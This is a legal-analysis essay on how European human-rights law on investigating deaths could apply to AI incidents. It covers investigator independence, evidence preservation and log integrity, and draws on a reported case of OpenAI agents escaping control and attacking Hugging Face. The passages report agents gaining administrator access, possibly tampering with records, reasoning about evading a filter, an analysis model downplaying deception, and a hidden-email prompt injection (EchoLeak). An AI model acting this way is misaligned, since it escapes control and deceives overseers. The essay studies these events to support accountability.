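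The European Court of Human Rights' *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania [GC]* (2019) applied similar reasoning to a survivor. A moving vehicle had pushed the applicant's car into a parked one, leaving him with a serious disability. Romanian authorities investigated all three drivers for more than eight years before dropping the case. The judges found no violation, by thirteen votes to four. They held that a civil remedy is normally enough once an initial investigation has established that nobody acted intentionally. But they noted that the expert reports and other evidence from the criminal investigation would probably have been essential to any civil claim.

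This initial phase may be the most valuable part of the duty for victims of AI systems. A crash or a suicide may look ordinary until someone reads the records. If police close the case as an accident before examining the AI system's role, the later civil remedy may be unusable in practice.

### Injury without death, and near misses

After an accident, the right to life can protect a survivor if the activity was dangerous by its very nature and put the person's life at real and imminent risk, or if the injuries were seriously life-threatening. The less obvious the danger of the activity, the more serious the injuries must be, particularly where detailed and plainly adequate rules already govern a risky private activity. In *Tănase*, the European Court of Human Rights added that the risk or injuries need only appear this grave when they occur. The duty to investigate then lasts until the authorities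 establish that the risk or injuries were not that grave.

Different rules apply when state agents use force. A survivor can rely on the right to life only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the force put their life at serious risk. Other assaults by state agents usually fall under Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Article 3 does not normally cover accidents, because negligence is not "treatment" to which someone has subjected the victim.

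The right to life sometimes covers a near miss, an event that could have caused grave harm but did not. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to a man whose attacker threatened to kill him while trying to break down his door with an axe, and to a detainee who survived repeated suicide attempts without serious injury. The court refused to apply it to former shipyard workers who had been exposed to asbestos but whose current health problems were not life-threatening. In climate cases, the court requires a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to a specific applicant's life, and the threat must be closely enough connected to the harm and close enough to it in time.

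Under these precedents, if an AI-controlled infusion pump began to deliver a lethal dose and a nurse stopped it, the patient could reasonably argue that the duty applied. The duty would probably not cover a laboratory test in which a model gave dangerous instructions to a researcher who never used them.

### Five incidents

If police act on a false match from facial recognition software and fatally shoot the wrong man, the duty applies in full because state agents used force and someone died. Investigators would have to examine what the officers believed and whether they had good reason to believe it, including the system's error rate and what their superiors had told them about it.

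As in *McCann*, the investigation might need to go beyond the officer who fired. In *Nika v. Albania*, a man died after being shot in the head at a demonstration outside the Albanian prime minister's office. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Albania*, the investigation concentrated on individual members of the National Guard and left open whether their commanders were responsible. An investigation into the police shooting would likewise have to examine the responsibility of whoever set the match threshold or ordered officers to rely on the software.

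The duty would still apply if an army used an AI system to select a target during armed conflict, but the European Court of Human Rights applies it realistically in such conditions. Fighting may delay investigators or force them to use less effective methods. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), which concerned deaths in active hostilities abroad, the Court applied this more lenient approach even to the work of civilian prosecutors at home, reasoning that the constraints of the battlefield affected the investigation as a whole. A victim's family could reply that fighting abroad does not stop investigators from reading a targeting system's logs on a server at home.

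A death caused by a self-driving car is closest to the existing cases on accidents. The police must investigate on their own initiative, and once they have ruled out intent, the state can normally leave the family to bring a civil claim. A criminal investigation might be necessary if the company and the regulator both knew that the software failed to recognise pedestrians at night but kept the cars on the road. The Court has already treated grave negligence in road safety as an exceptional case. A government can argue that adequate regulation has reduced the risk of ordinary driving, but this would be harder to argue for driverless cars if it had few rules for them.

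The law is less settled on a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The duty to investigate extends to suicide, but the Court has mainly required states to prevent suicide among prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients, for whom the authorities have particular responsibility. For a person living at home, a state would probably meet its obligations by carrying out an initial investigation and making an effective civil claim against the company possible. Prosecutors could go further where encouraging suicide is a crime, but they would have to show that a person or company had committed the offence, since existing criminal law does not treat a model as an offender.

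Relatives may find the chatbot conversations only months later, when they manage to unlock a phone. The European Court of Human Rights has held that authorities must take further steps, even in a closed case, when credible new evidence emerges that is relevant to identifying and prosecuting the perpetrator of an unlawful killing. This rule would cover a chatbot transcript only if the transcript gave real grounds to suspect a crime, but it still gives police a reason not to dismiss a transcript just because it arrived late.

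In the fourth case, criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, the intensive care systems fail, and a patient dies. This calls for a criminal investigation because the attack was deliberate, even if the attackers only wanted money. In cases of contract killing, the Court requires investigators to look beyond the hitman for whoever commissioned the murder. Investigators here should similarly look beyond the software for the people who directed it, wherever they live. They would also need medical evidence on whether the patient would have survived without the attack.

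Investigators would need to examine the hospital's own conduct separately. Weak security might be ordinary negligence. It would be more serious if the authorities had known that an attack could cut patients off from emergency treatment and had done nothing, because the Court has held states responsible for known, systemic failures of emergency care. If an agent attacked the hospital without being told to, there might be no intentional crime to investigate. The state would still have to establish this, and then consider whether the people who ran the agent had been grossly negligent.

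The Hugging Face attack comes closest to that last possibility, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone faced a real and imminent risk of death. The American officials who subpoenaed OpenAI were using domestic powers, and no government violated the right to life by leaving OpenAI and researchers it had invited to examine the transcripts. For this incident, governments and companies could choose to use the standards of an effective investigation as a model.

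### Is frontier AI development a dangerous activity?

The result might be different if courts classed frontier AI development (the training and testing of the most capable models) as a dangerous activity. Grave negligence leading to deaths would then more readily require a criminal investigation, and survivors could invoke the right to life even if their injuries were not severe, provided the activity had put them at real and imminent risk. Under *Öneryıldız*, regulation of dangerous activities must also include procedures for identifying shortcomings and the errors of those responsible. This requirement is part of the duty to protect life, not the duty to investigate a death, but it could oblige a state to have some means of learning from near misses.

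The argument for the classification is serious. In *Öneryıldız* the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life extends to every activity, public or private, that could cause deaths. The judges were not persuaded by Turkey's objection that this approach could allow claims from people who merely lived near an airport or a nuclear power station. The court's concern about access to knowledge also applies to AI, because outsiders can rarely explain a failure without information from the developer. OpenAI lost control of agents that it had deliberately run without its usual safeguards, which is evidence that containment can fail at a leading company.

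Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though it is uncertain how dangerous AI is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against potentially irreversible harm. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

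However, the dangers in the decided cases were physical and well understood. Experts had warned of methane at the rubbish tip, and the danger of munitions exploding is common knowledge. Training a model does not by itself endanger people living near the data centre. Deaths would usually result from how other people later chose to use the model, and most uses are harmless. In climate cases, the Court has required an ascertainable and imminent threat to a specific person, which would also be hard to show for a general risk of human extinction.

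The precautionary argument has its own gaps. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope and that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Their conclusion also concerns a duty to regulate, and a duty to investigate would need a further argument. The point about knowledge can also weaken a victim's case. In *Öneryıldız* the officials knew of the danger and had the power to act, whereas a government that knows much less than an AI company may not have been grossly negligent.

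Under current case law, a claim that all frontier AI development is inherently dangerous would probably fail. A claim about a particular activity would be stronger, such as testing agents on cyberattacks without safeguards or letting an unproven model control a chemical plant. Bereaved families may not need to show that the activity was inherently dangerous. The European Court of Human Rights has also required criminal investigations after denials of healthcare and police inaction over domestic violence, where the decisive factor was how serious the negligence was.

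### Discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy

Many harms from AI systems are not life-threatening. A welfare agency's software may wrongly flag families from one ethnic group as likely fraudsters, or a stranger may use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real schoolgirl. The European Convention protects private life in Article 8 and prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights in Article 14. Article 13 entitles anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated these rights to an effective remedy before a national authority. Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a similar remedy.

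A court, an equality body or a data protection authority may provide an effective remedy without an investigation if it can examine the substance of the complaint and grant appropriate relief. But in the welfare example, a family can hardly prove discrimination without learning that software made the assessment and how it treated other people. A remedy that never gave the family or the deciding body this information could be ineffective in practice. The people whose private data the agents exposed at Hugging Face might also have a privacy claim, though what a state owed them would depend on how sensitive the data was and what protection was already available.

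Serious attacks on private life can require more. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify who had posted it. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because Finland had not made an effective investigation possible. The schoolgirl's family could rely on this judgment fairly directly, because using AI to make the pictures changes neither the harm nor the need to identify whoever published them.

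Authorities investigating a violent attack must also take all reasonable steps to uncover any discriminatory motive. Software that misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others has no such motive, so requiring investigators to examine its bias after a police shooting would extend the rule.

### The United States

The United States is not a party to the European Convention, so its citizens cannot take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights. It is bound under international law by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it ratified in 1992. But the Senate attached a declaration that Articles 1 to 27, which include the right to life and the right to a remedy, are not self-executing, so people cannot enforce them directly in American courts without further legislation. The Supreme Court described the Covenant this way in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*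 (2004).

Americans also cannot bring individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows them. The Committee can still question the government when reviewing the country's record. The government has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both within US territory and subject to US jurisdiction. On that view, and contrary to the Committee's reading, the United States would owe nothing under the Covenant to a person abroad harmed by an American company's model.

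In 1999 Jessica Lenahan's estranged husband abducted their three daughters in Colorado, and police did not enforce a restraining order against him despite her repeated calls. The girls were later found dead in his truck. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced. In *Jessica Lenahan (Gonzales) v. United States* (2011), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had violated the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, and recommended a full investigation into how the girls had died. The United States does not regard the Declaration as binding.

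American authorities can still investigate an AI incident. Police and coroners examine suspicious deaths, prosecutors can bring charges, and families can sue for wrongful death. But if those authorities do too little, a family has no court in which to enforce the international duty. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the duty generally falls on the state that had jurisdiction over the victim at the time of death. If an American chatbot contributed to a suicide in Lyon, the family could therefore hold France to the European standards, even if most of the evidence were in California.

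## How independent the investigators must be

The state that owes the investigation must put people in charge who are independent of anyone who may be responsible. The European Court of Human Rights requires that investigators have no hierarchical or institutional connection with those implicated, which normally rules out a suspect's employees, superiors and direct colleagues. Investigators must also be independent in practice, which the Court judges largely by what they did.

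The test comes from cases about killings by police and soldiers, where public confidence in the state's monopoly on force is at stake. The European Court of Human Rights also applies it when patients die in medical care, in both public and private hospitals. A death involving a private company's AI system would resemble those hospital cases, so the test would very probably apply to it too.

### Sufficient independence

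In February 2004 Cihan Tunç, a Turkish conscript, died of a gunshot wound while on guard duty with the gendarmerie, a military force that does police work. Another conscript, M.S., was the last person to see him alive. A military prosecutor concluded that the shooting was an accident, and a military court upheld his decision. The prosecutor and the judges were each subject to appraisal by their unit commander, and these appraisals counted towards promotion. One of the three judges was a serving officer.

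In *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey* (2013), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Turkey asked for a rehearing, and in 2015 the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, found no violation by twelve votes to five.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguished the independence required of investigators from that required of trial courts. A trial court must be independent as an end in itself, and judges assess this by looking at factors such as its members' appointment and terms of office. Investigators must be independent because this helps establish what happened, as do adequate investigative measures, promptness and the family's involvement. The Grand Chamber therefore examined the investigation as a whole and asked whether the investigators were sufficiently independent of the people and structures that might be responsible. It applied stricter scrutiny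 because the formal guarantees of independence were weak, but it did not decide the case on that basis alone.

The prosecutor had no ties to M.S. or to the gendarmes at the site, and nothing in his conduct suggested bias. He went straight to the hospital, supervised the autopsy and ordered swabs from M.S.'s hands. The military court at first allowed the family's appeal and ordered further inquiries, which led to a reconstruction of the shooting.

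The Grand Chamber distinguished an earlier Ukrainian case, *Sergey Shevchenko*, in which the Court had found a violation. An air force lieutenant had been found dead with two gunshot wounds, and his commanding officer led the first inquiry. Later investigators had no protection against pressure from their superiors, favoured suicide as the explanation from the outset and never carried out a reconstruction that a court had ordered.

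The title of a 2015 legal commentary, *Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation*, presents the *Tunç* ruling as a reversal. The ruling makes things harder for families, who may have to show how a tie affected an investigation when they have seen only part of its records. But it may help an AI company less than it helped Turkey, because the Grand Chamber stressed that suspicion had fallen on one conscript and not on the security forces as an institution. After an AI incident, suspicion will often fall on decisions the company made as an organisation about training, testing and release.

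### Colleagues at the scene

An Amsterdam police officer shot and killed Moravia Ramsahai, who had stolen a scooter at gunpoint and drawn his pistol during the arrest. In *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the shooting did not violate the right to life. It still found, by sixteen votes to one, that the police investigation had not been independent enough.

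The national department that investigates police officers took fifteen and a half hours to become involved, and the Dutch government did not explain the delay. During that time, the officer's own force examined the scene, went door to door for witnesses and held the first interviews. The government argued that evidence might disappear if local police had to wait. The judges accepted that risk, but saw no special reason for the force to have done more than secure the area. The national department later repeated some of the work and sent the local force on further inquiries. The judges held that the department's involvement could not "remove the taint", because supervision by an independent authority is not enough if the officer's colleagues do the investigating.

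The Court was more lenient about the prosecutor in charge, who was responsible for police work at the officer's own station. It would have preferred a prosecutor with no such connection. But the chief prosecutor had final responsibility, and the family had been able to challenge the decision not to prosecute before an independent tribunal. The Grand Chamber noted in *Tunç* that such a review cannot always repair an investigation, because it often comes too late.

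The Netherlands issued new rules in 2006. Local police were to cordon off the area, care for the injured and take witnesses' names. They were to investigate only where this was unavoidable. Forensic specialists were to come from another region.

An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. Its engineers will usually be the first to respond, so they have to stop a runaway agent and copy the records. By analogy with the Dutch rules, they should then hand over all the records without deciding which ones matter. OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, nine days before the outside researchers arrived. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company selected the early transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". This was a sensible way to start, but it produced less than a quarter of the transcripts that the researchers eventually received.

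### Experts from a small profession

Few police officers or prosecutors could interpret an AI model's records without specialists, and those specialists must be independent too. *Bajić v. Croatia* (2012) concerned a woman who died after treatment at a Zagreb hospital. Her brother blamed her doctor, a well-known professor at the city's medical faculty. All the experts whose reports the authorities relied on were professors at the same faculty, and one also headed a department at the hospital.

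The trial court had asked the medical faculty in Rijeka, another city, for a report to avoid doubts about experts from "a relatively small professional environment such as Zagreb". A higher court sent the matter back to the Zagreb faculty because the replacement expert was not a sworn court expert. The Croatian courts then acquitted the doctor.

The European Court of Human Rights objected that the experts, whose findings had been decisive, could not appear impartial because they were colleagues of the accused doctor. It took no position on whether their reports were correct. The Croatian courts had repeatedly refused the brother's requests to disqualify the experts and had never asked them directly about their connection with the doctor.

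Another Croatian patient later complained that independent experts were impossible to find, because all the competent ones worked with the doctors under suspicion. In *Jurica v. Croatia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that she had still had an effective procedure for claiming compensation. It held that working at a state-funded medical institution did not in itself justify fears that an expert was biased. Croatian law allowed experts to be disqualified, and the Croatian courts had let the parties question them in open court and had ordered new reports on disputed points. *Jurica* concerned an injury and a civil claim, so the standard may be stricter after a death. Still, the two cases suggest that a state may use experts from a small profession if the parties can challenge them, but should avoid using experts from the suspect's own institution.

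### Possible investigators of an AI incident

The European judgments suggest, by analogy, the following results if a state relied mainly on one of these investigators after a death involving an AI system.

| Investigator | Tie to those implicated | Safeguard that might cure it | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Employment; some may have built or supervised the system | None if they lead; they can secure records and give evidence | Not independent |
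| Developer's law firm or security contractor | The developer selects, instructs and pays them; lawyers owe it loyalty | A public authority directs the work and repeats the decisive parts | Not independent while the developer is the client |
| Paid auditor | Fees and the hope of further business | A public body appoints and pays the auditor and sets the scope | Doubtful if the developer appoints; probably sufficient if a public body does |
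| Unpaid non-profit that depends on the company for access | The company can refuse access next time | A legal right of access, with control over scope and publication | Doubtful as the sole investigator |
| Regulator | It may have approved the system or missed warnings | Another body examines the regulator's own conduct; a court can review the result | Probably sufficient for the company's conduct, not for its own |
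| Government that uses or promotes the system | Its officials may be responsible, or it may want the system to succeed | Investigators outside the responsible agency's chain of command; court review | Not independent if the agency investigates itself; otherwise possibly sufficient |

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review of the Hugging Face attack. The committee may have improved the review, but it could not have made OpenAI's staff independent, since even supervision by an outside authority did not make up for the investigators' lack of independence in *Ramsahai*.

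Employees may also come under pressure about what they publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats allegations, first reported by WIRED, that OpenAI had become more guarded about unfavourable findings from its economic research team and that at least two employees left as a result. But these allegations concern research on topics such as job losses, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat an incident investigation.

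Payment alone does not disqualify an investigator. States pay their own forensic experts, and the judges in *Jurica* accepted experts from a state-funded institution. An auditor's independence is harder to establish when the company under investigation pays the fee and can hire someone else next time.

A regulator could depend on a developer for information and still be independent. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Ramsahai* that prosecutors inevitably rely on the police for information and support, but said problems may arise when a prosecutor has a close working relationship with a particular force. A regulator whose staff worked for years alongside one developer could face the same objection.

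Two Turkish cases show how much the quality of an investigation matters when its independence from the government is in doubt. In both, a provincial administrative council of doubtful independence from the executive supervised the investigation. The Court found a violation in *Güleç* (1998), about a death at a demonstration, where the inquiry had also been neither thorough nor adversarial. It found none in *Tanrıbilir* (2000), about a death in custody, because the preliminary investigation had been detailed. A government's general wish to see its AI industry grow would be a less direct interest than the government's interest in these cases. But if a ministry had bought the system and told its staff to rely on it, its officials would be potential suspects and could not run the inquiry.

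### Control over scope, dates and redaction

An investigator with no formal tie to a company can still lack independence if the company decides what to investigate. In *Tunç*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the prosecutor had directed the investigation himself and that the gendarmes had only assisted him. In the investigation of OpenAI, the company set the dates, had to agree to the questions and could redact non-public information. If someone had died, a state could not safely have relied on that inquiry alone.

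OpenAI said that by 19 July, the day before it copied the message board, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers running it. They could therefore have altered or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from after 13 July.

The agreed questions also excluded some obvious leads. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The outside team had no mandate to pursue this, or to find out whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The European Court of Human Rights has treated a failure to explore clearly necessary lines of inquiry as a sign that investigators lacked independence, and a contract that ruled out those lines in advance would do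 little to excuse that failure.

An investigator can redact sensitive material, as public authorities do, and still be independent, provided the investigator makes the final decision about what to publish. The investigator can consider a company's objections, but if publication requires the company's consent, the investigator does not fully control the findings.

METR had accepted tighter terms a year earlier. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain a freely downloadable model for dangerous uses. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI also supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. In 2026, OpenAI could redact only non-public information.

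A company can influence investigators who hope to work with it again, even if it removes nothing from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that concern about future inquiries had affected their judgement calls. The military prosecutor in *Tunç* faced comparable pressure, because a commander's appraisal of him could affect his promotion. But nobody suspected that commander of any part in the death. OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, and METR would need its cooperation again.

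A judge following *Tunç* would ask how far the pressure had weakened the researchers' conclusions. Outsiders can't easily tell that from a general admission. The admission gives them reason to read the report with care, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that OpenAI could refuse future access or end free use of its models, and that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another thought the report was much better than an account from the company alone. The second view also fits the case law, because a state can use evidence from an investigator who isn't independent if the state also investigates for itself.

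### Analysis with the company's own model

The outside researchers did most of their reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model's cybersecurity filters caused problems until OpenAI gave the researchers a way to use it without the filters. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. A less cooperative company could use its control over the model to obstruct an investigation.

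Under European case law, investigators must be independent of the people and organisations that may be responsible. A model is neither a person nor an organisation, so the legal question is whether the investigators are independent of OpenAI. The Court does allow members of an implicated organisation to do some technical work. In *Tunç*, gendarmes took samples and ran ballistic tests after a death in their own corps, but they were not direct colleagues of the suspect and the prosecutor kept control.

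GPT-5.6 Sol had to judge whether other agents had been deceptive. That is more subjective than a ballistic test, which a second laboratory can repeat, and closer to the expert opinions in *Bajić*. For example, one agent had reasoned that a different piece of code would look less suspicious. GPT-5.6 Sol played this down, claiming that the context concerned an automated filter and not a person.

That reading may be right, but the finding that agents seldom tried to hide from people depends heavily on such readings. Wijk and colleagues noted that it matched the impression of OpenAI's researchers, who were not independent either. The model also made mistakes that may not have come from bias. When it searched for falsified records, it missed some, including those of the agent that had founded the message board.

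Investigators could reduce the risk by repeating the analysis with a different developer's model, or with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that the report leaves unclear whether the researchers were free to do this. Investigators could also plant known deceptions in some transcripts, measure how many the model flags, and have people read a random sample of transcripts in full. The case law does not require any of these steps, but by analogy with *Bajić*, a state could reasonably use the company's model to search and sort records but should not treat its output as decisive on whether there was deception.

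### The argument from skill

Companies can reply that hardly anyone outside the laboratories has the skill to investigate these systems. The OpenAI inquiry partly supports them. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the researchers examined 18.8 million entries in the message board's storage that they did not already have. They also needed OpenAI to retrieve the exact times of 20 agent actions so they could test their reconstruction of the timeline. The European Court of Human Rights recognised a similar need in *Tunç*, saying that a ban on using police experts would unacceptably restrict the justice system in many cases.

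This is a good reason to take evidence and technical help from insiders, but not to let them select the evidence or write the conclusions. Outsiders also have some of the necessary skill. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR published a report in May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed internal models and non-public information. However, METR gained this experience with the companies' permission, so its expertise partly depends on the same goodwill that creates its conflict of interest.

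People also move between developers and their critics. Gizmodo notes that Tom Cunningham, who reportedly left OpenAI over its handling of economic research, now works at METR. A former employee no longer has a hierarchical tie to the company, and one who resigned in protest might be biased against it. An investigating authority could ask every expert about past employment, shareholdings and confidentiality agreements, and give the family the answers in time to object. The Croatian courts in *Bajić* never asked the Zagreb professors even the basic question.

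## Preserving logs and starting in time

Even fully independent investigators need evidence, and the authorities must take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure it. The European Court of Human Rights gives eyewitness testimony, forensic evidence and, where appropriate, an autopsy as examples. The list is open, so it does not exclude machine records. The closest precedent for them is the *Benzer* case, about the bombed Turkish villages.

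### The flight log in *Benzer*

On 26 March 1994, aircraft bombed two villages in south-east Turkey, killing more than thirty people. The government blamed the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. A local prosecutor heard about it the same day. According to the full judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, no prosecutor tried to visit the villages in the aftermath, only one of the dead received a post-mortem examination, and prosecutors never questioned any member of the military.

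Years later a military prosecutor asked the air force whether it had flown over the villages. The air force said it had not, and he closed his investigation in 2006 without ever asking to examine the flight logs himself. The judges criticised him for leaving the matter to the military, "who, in fact, were the suspects in his investigation".

The Civil Aviation Directorate had in fact drawn up a flight log, which the villagers' lawyers produced in 2012, after the government had filed its arguments without mentioning it. It recorded two air force missions that day to places ten nautical miles west and north-west of the town of Şırnak, roughly where the villages lay. The planes reached their targets at 11.00 and 11.20, and the villagers had always said that the bombs fell late in the morning.

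In *Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights called the failure to investigate this log the most crucial of many omissions. It told Turkey to carry out a new criminal investigation using the log.

By analogy, police investigating a death that involves an AI system should obtain the logs themselves, not just the company's account of them. They should also look for records of the same event held by an organisation with less at stake, such as a cloud host or a phone network. The analogy is weaker on motive. The judges concluded that the Turkish authorities had been unwilling to establish the truth, whereas a police force might fail to ask for a chatbot's logs because nobody knew they existed. That would be a less serious failing, but it could still make the investigation inadequate if the logs were an obvious line of inquiry.

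### How soon is prompt?

When soldiers visited the villages some fourteen years after the bombing, they found no evidence because too much time had passed. The European Court of Human Rights observes that after a recent death, investigators often need to act quickly to preserve vital evidence and question witnesses while their memories are fresh. In *Ramsahai*, the Amsterdam police shooting, it faulted investigators for not testing the officers' hands for gunshot residue and not separating the officers before questioning, omissions that nobody could have corrected a month later.

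Most of the delays the Court has condemned are far longer. They include inquests that began eight and thirteen years after the deaths, and an investigation still pending after more than twenty-three years. The Court has also accepted lengthy investigations where the work was difficult, such as those into killings by unknown members of a criminal organisation. None of these judgments sets a deadline in days.

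Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Police who opened an investigation eight weeks after a death would be quick by the standard of the decided cases, but the conversation might already have been deleted. The promptness rule is therefore sensibly read as requiring authorities to act before the evidence is deleted, at least where they know or could easily find out when that will happen. Securing records takes hours or days, and the analysis can then take months without harming the case.

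### The records and what they can prove

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and they use the term without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. They match each group to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. The table below adds staff messages to their list of records and treats monitoring alerts separately.

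| Record | Usual holder | How it disappears | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Developer or deployer; the user's device | Automatic expiry; deletion by the user; a contract under which the company stores nothing | What the user asked and what the model answered |
| System instructions | Whoever wrote them, often both developer and deployer | A newer version overwrites them | The goals and limits that people set for the model |
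| Full transcript, with any chain of thought | Developer; sometimes the deployer | Expiry, early cut-offs and resets | The order of outputs and actions, with clues to the reasons |
| Tool and network logs | Deployer, cloud host and any outside service the agent reached | Short storage periods; rebuilding of the affected machine | What the agent did to other systems, as a check on the transcript |
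| Monitoring alerts | The company's security or safety team | Expiry after someone dismisses them | When staff could have known, and how they responded |
| Model version, configuration and change history | Developer; the deployer for its own settings | Updates and retirement of the model | Which system ran, and whether a recent change might explain its behaviour |
| Staff messages | Both companies; employees' own phones | Disappearing-message settings; departures | Who knew of a risk, who made a decision and why |

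A user's copy of a conversation often will not reveal what caused an incident. In May 2025, someone changed the system instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could not see the changed instructions. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made a model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. To test an explanation like that, investigators need the history of changes as well as the version that was running. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, adds that problems can also arise when a company retrains a model or responds to an earlier incident.

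Researchers found a weakness, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults might need different repairs. Investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the documentation of Microsoft's defences to determine which fault occurred.

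Even a complete activity log can lack relevant information. If an agent works through a browser, images of the current session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Staff messages matter because the duty to investigate extends to human decisions. If someone had died after OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the June test run, the staff's messages might show whether they had misread the alert or had understood the danger and carried on. Under *Öneryıldız*, that difference can decide whether the state must open a criminal investigation.

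### Securing the records

European case law does not prescribe a technical procedure, but following ordinary digital forensics procedure would be good evidence that the authorities had taken reasonable steps.

The company should first stop deleting relevant records, which requires switching off automatic expiry for the accounts, machines and staff channels concerned. The authorities should ask anyone else who holds relevant records to do the same. After the Hugging Face attack, the holders included OpenAI, Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal whose rented computing environment the agents had also broken into, and an outside service through which agents had shared files. Evidence on affected machines should be copied before emergency repairs, because a rebuild like the one OpenAI carried out on its package service can erase it.

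Next, engineers should copy the records, starting with those that will disappear soonest, such as the memory of a running machine. They should copy entire data stores, because a selection reflects what somebody thought was important at the time. OpenAI had copied the message board's entire storage, about 20 million files and directories, so Wijk and colleagues could check that the entries outside their own dataset did not look like deliberate communication.

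OpenAI made this copy a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An earlier copy would have left less room for doubt about tampering, though OpenAI had not yet discovered its agents' role.

The engineers then fingerprint each file with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a string usually written as 64 characters, with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Changing a single comma in a transcript gives a completely different string, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. Anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation. If the strings match, the file is the one the engineers fingerprinted.

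The company should give the list of hashes to a court, a regulator or the police straight away, since it could otherwise edit a file and calculate a new hash. Even then, a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since it was hashed, and the record may already have been false at that point.

The chain of custody covers what happened to each file before and after that moment. For a transcript, it should record the engineer who exported it, the system it came from, the time, everyone who held it afterwards, and the exact search that selected the transcript. The last large set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied came from a search for the message board's address within a fixed range of dates. A critic can work out what such a search would miss, such as an agent that communicated only by another route. The earlier search for signs of intrusion combined many keywords and was much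 harder to assess.

### Testing for missing records

Authentic files with a perfect custody record may still be only a fraction of what existed. Investigators can check for missing records by comparing two sets that should overlap. If every message on the board came from an agent, and the investigators have every agent's transcript, each message should appear in a transcript at the point where the agent wrote it.

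If investigators draw 100 messages at random and find a matching transcript for every one, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 3 per cent of all messages lack a transcript. If 3 per cent lacked one, the chance of drawing 100 messages that all had one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048, and a larger share would make that chance smaller. At that confidence level, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a limit of 1 per cent takes about 300 messages.

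Wijk and colleagues ran this test on their final set of about 1,300 transcripts, using 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July and leaving out file transfers. They found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace one at all. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its categories is probably off by one.)

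The six partial matches show how records go missing. Some messages were dated after their author's transcript ended, in one case by about three and a half hours. Two came from one agent whose container, the sealed-off environment it ran in, had been reset, which wiped its recent history. In its chain of thought, that agent noted seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

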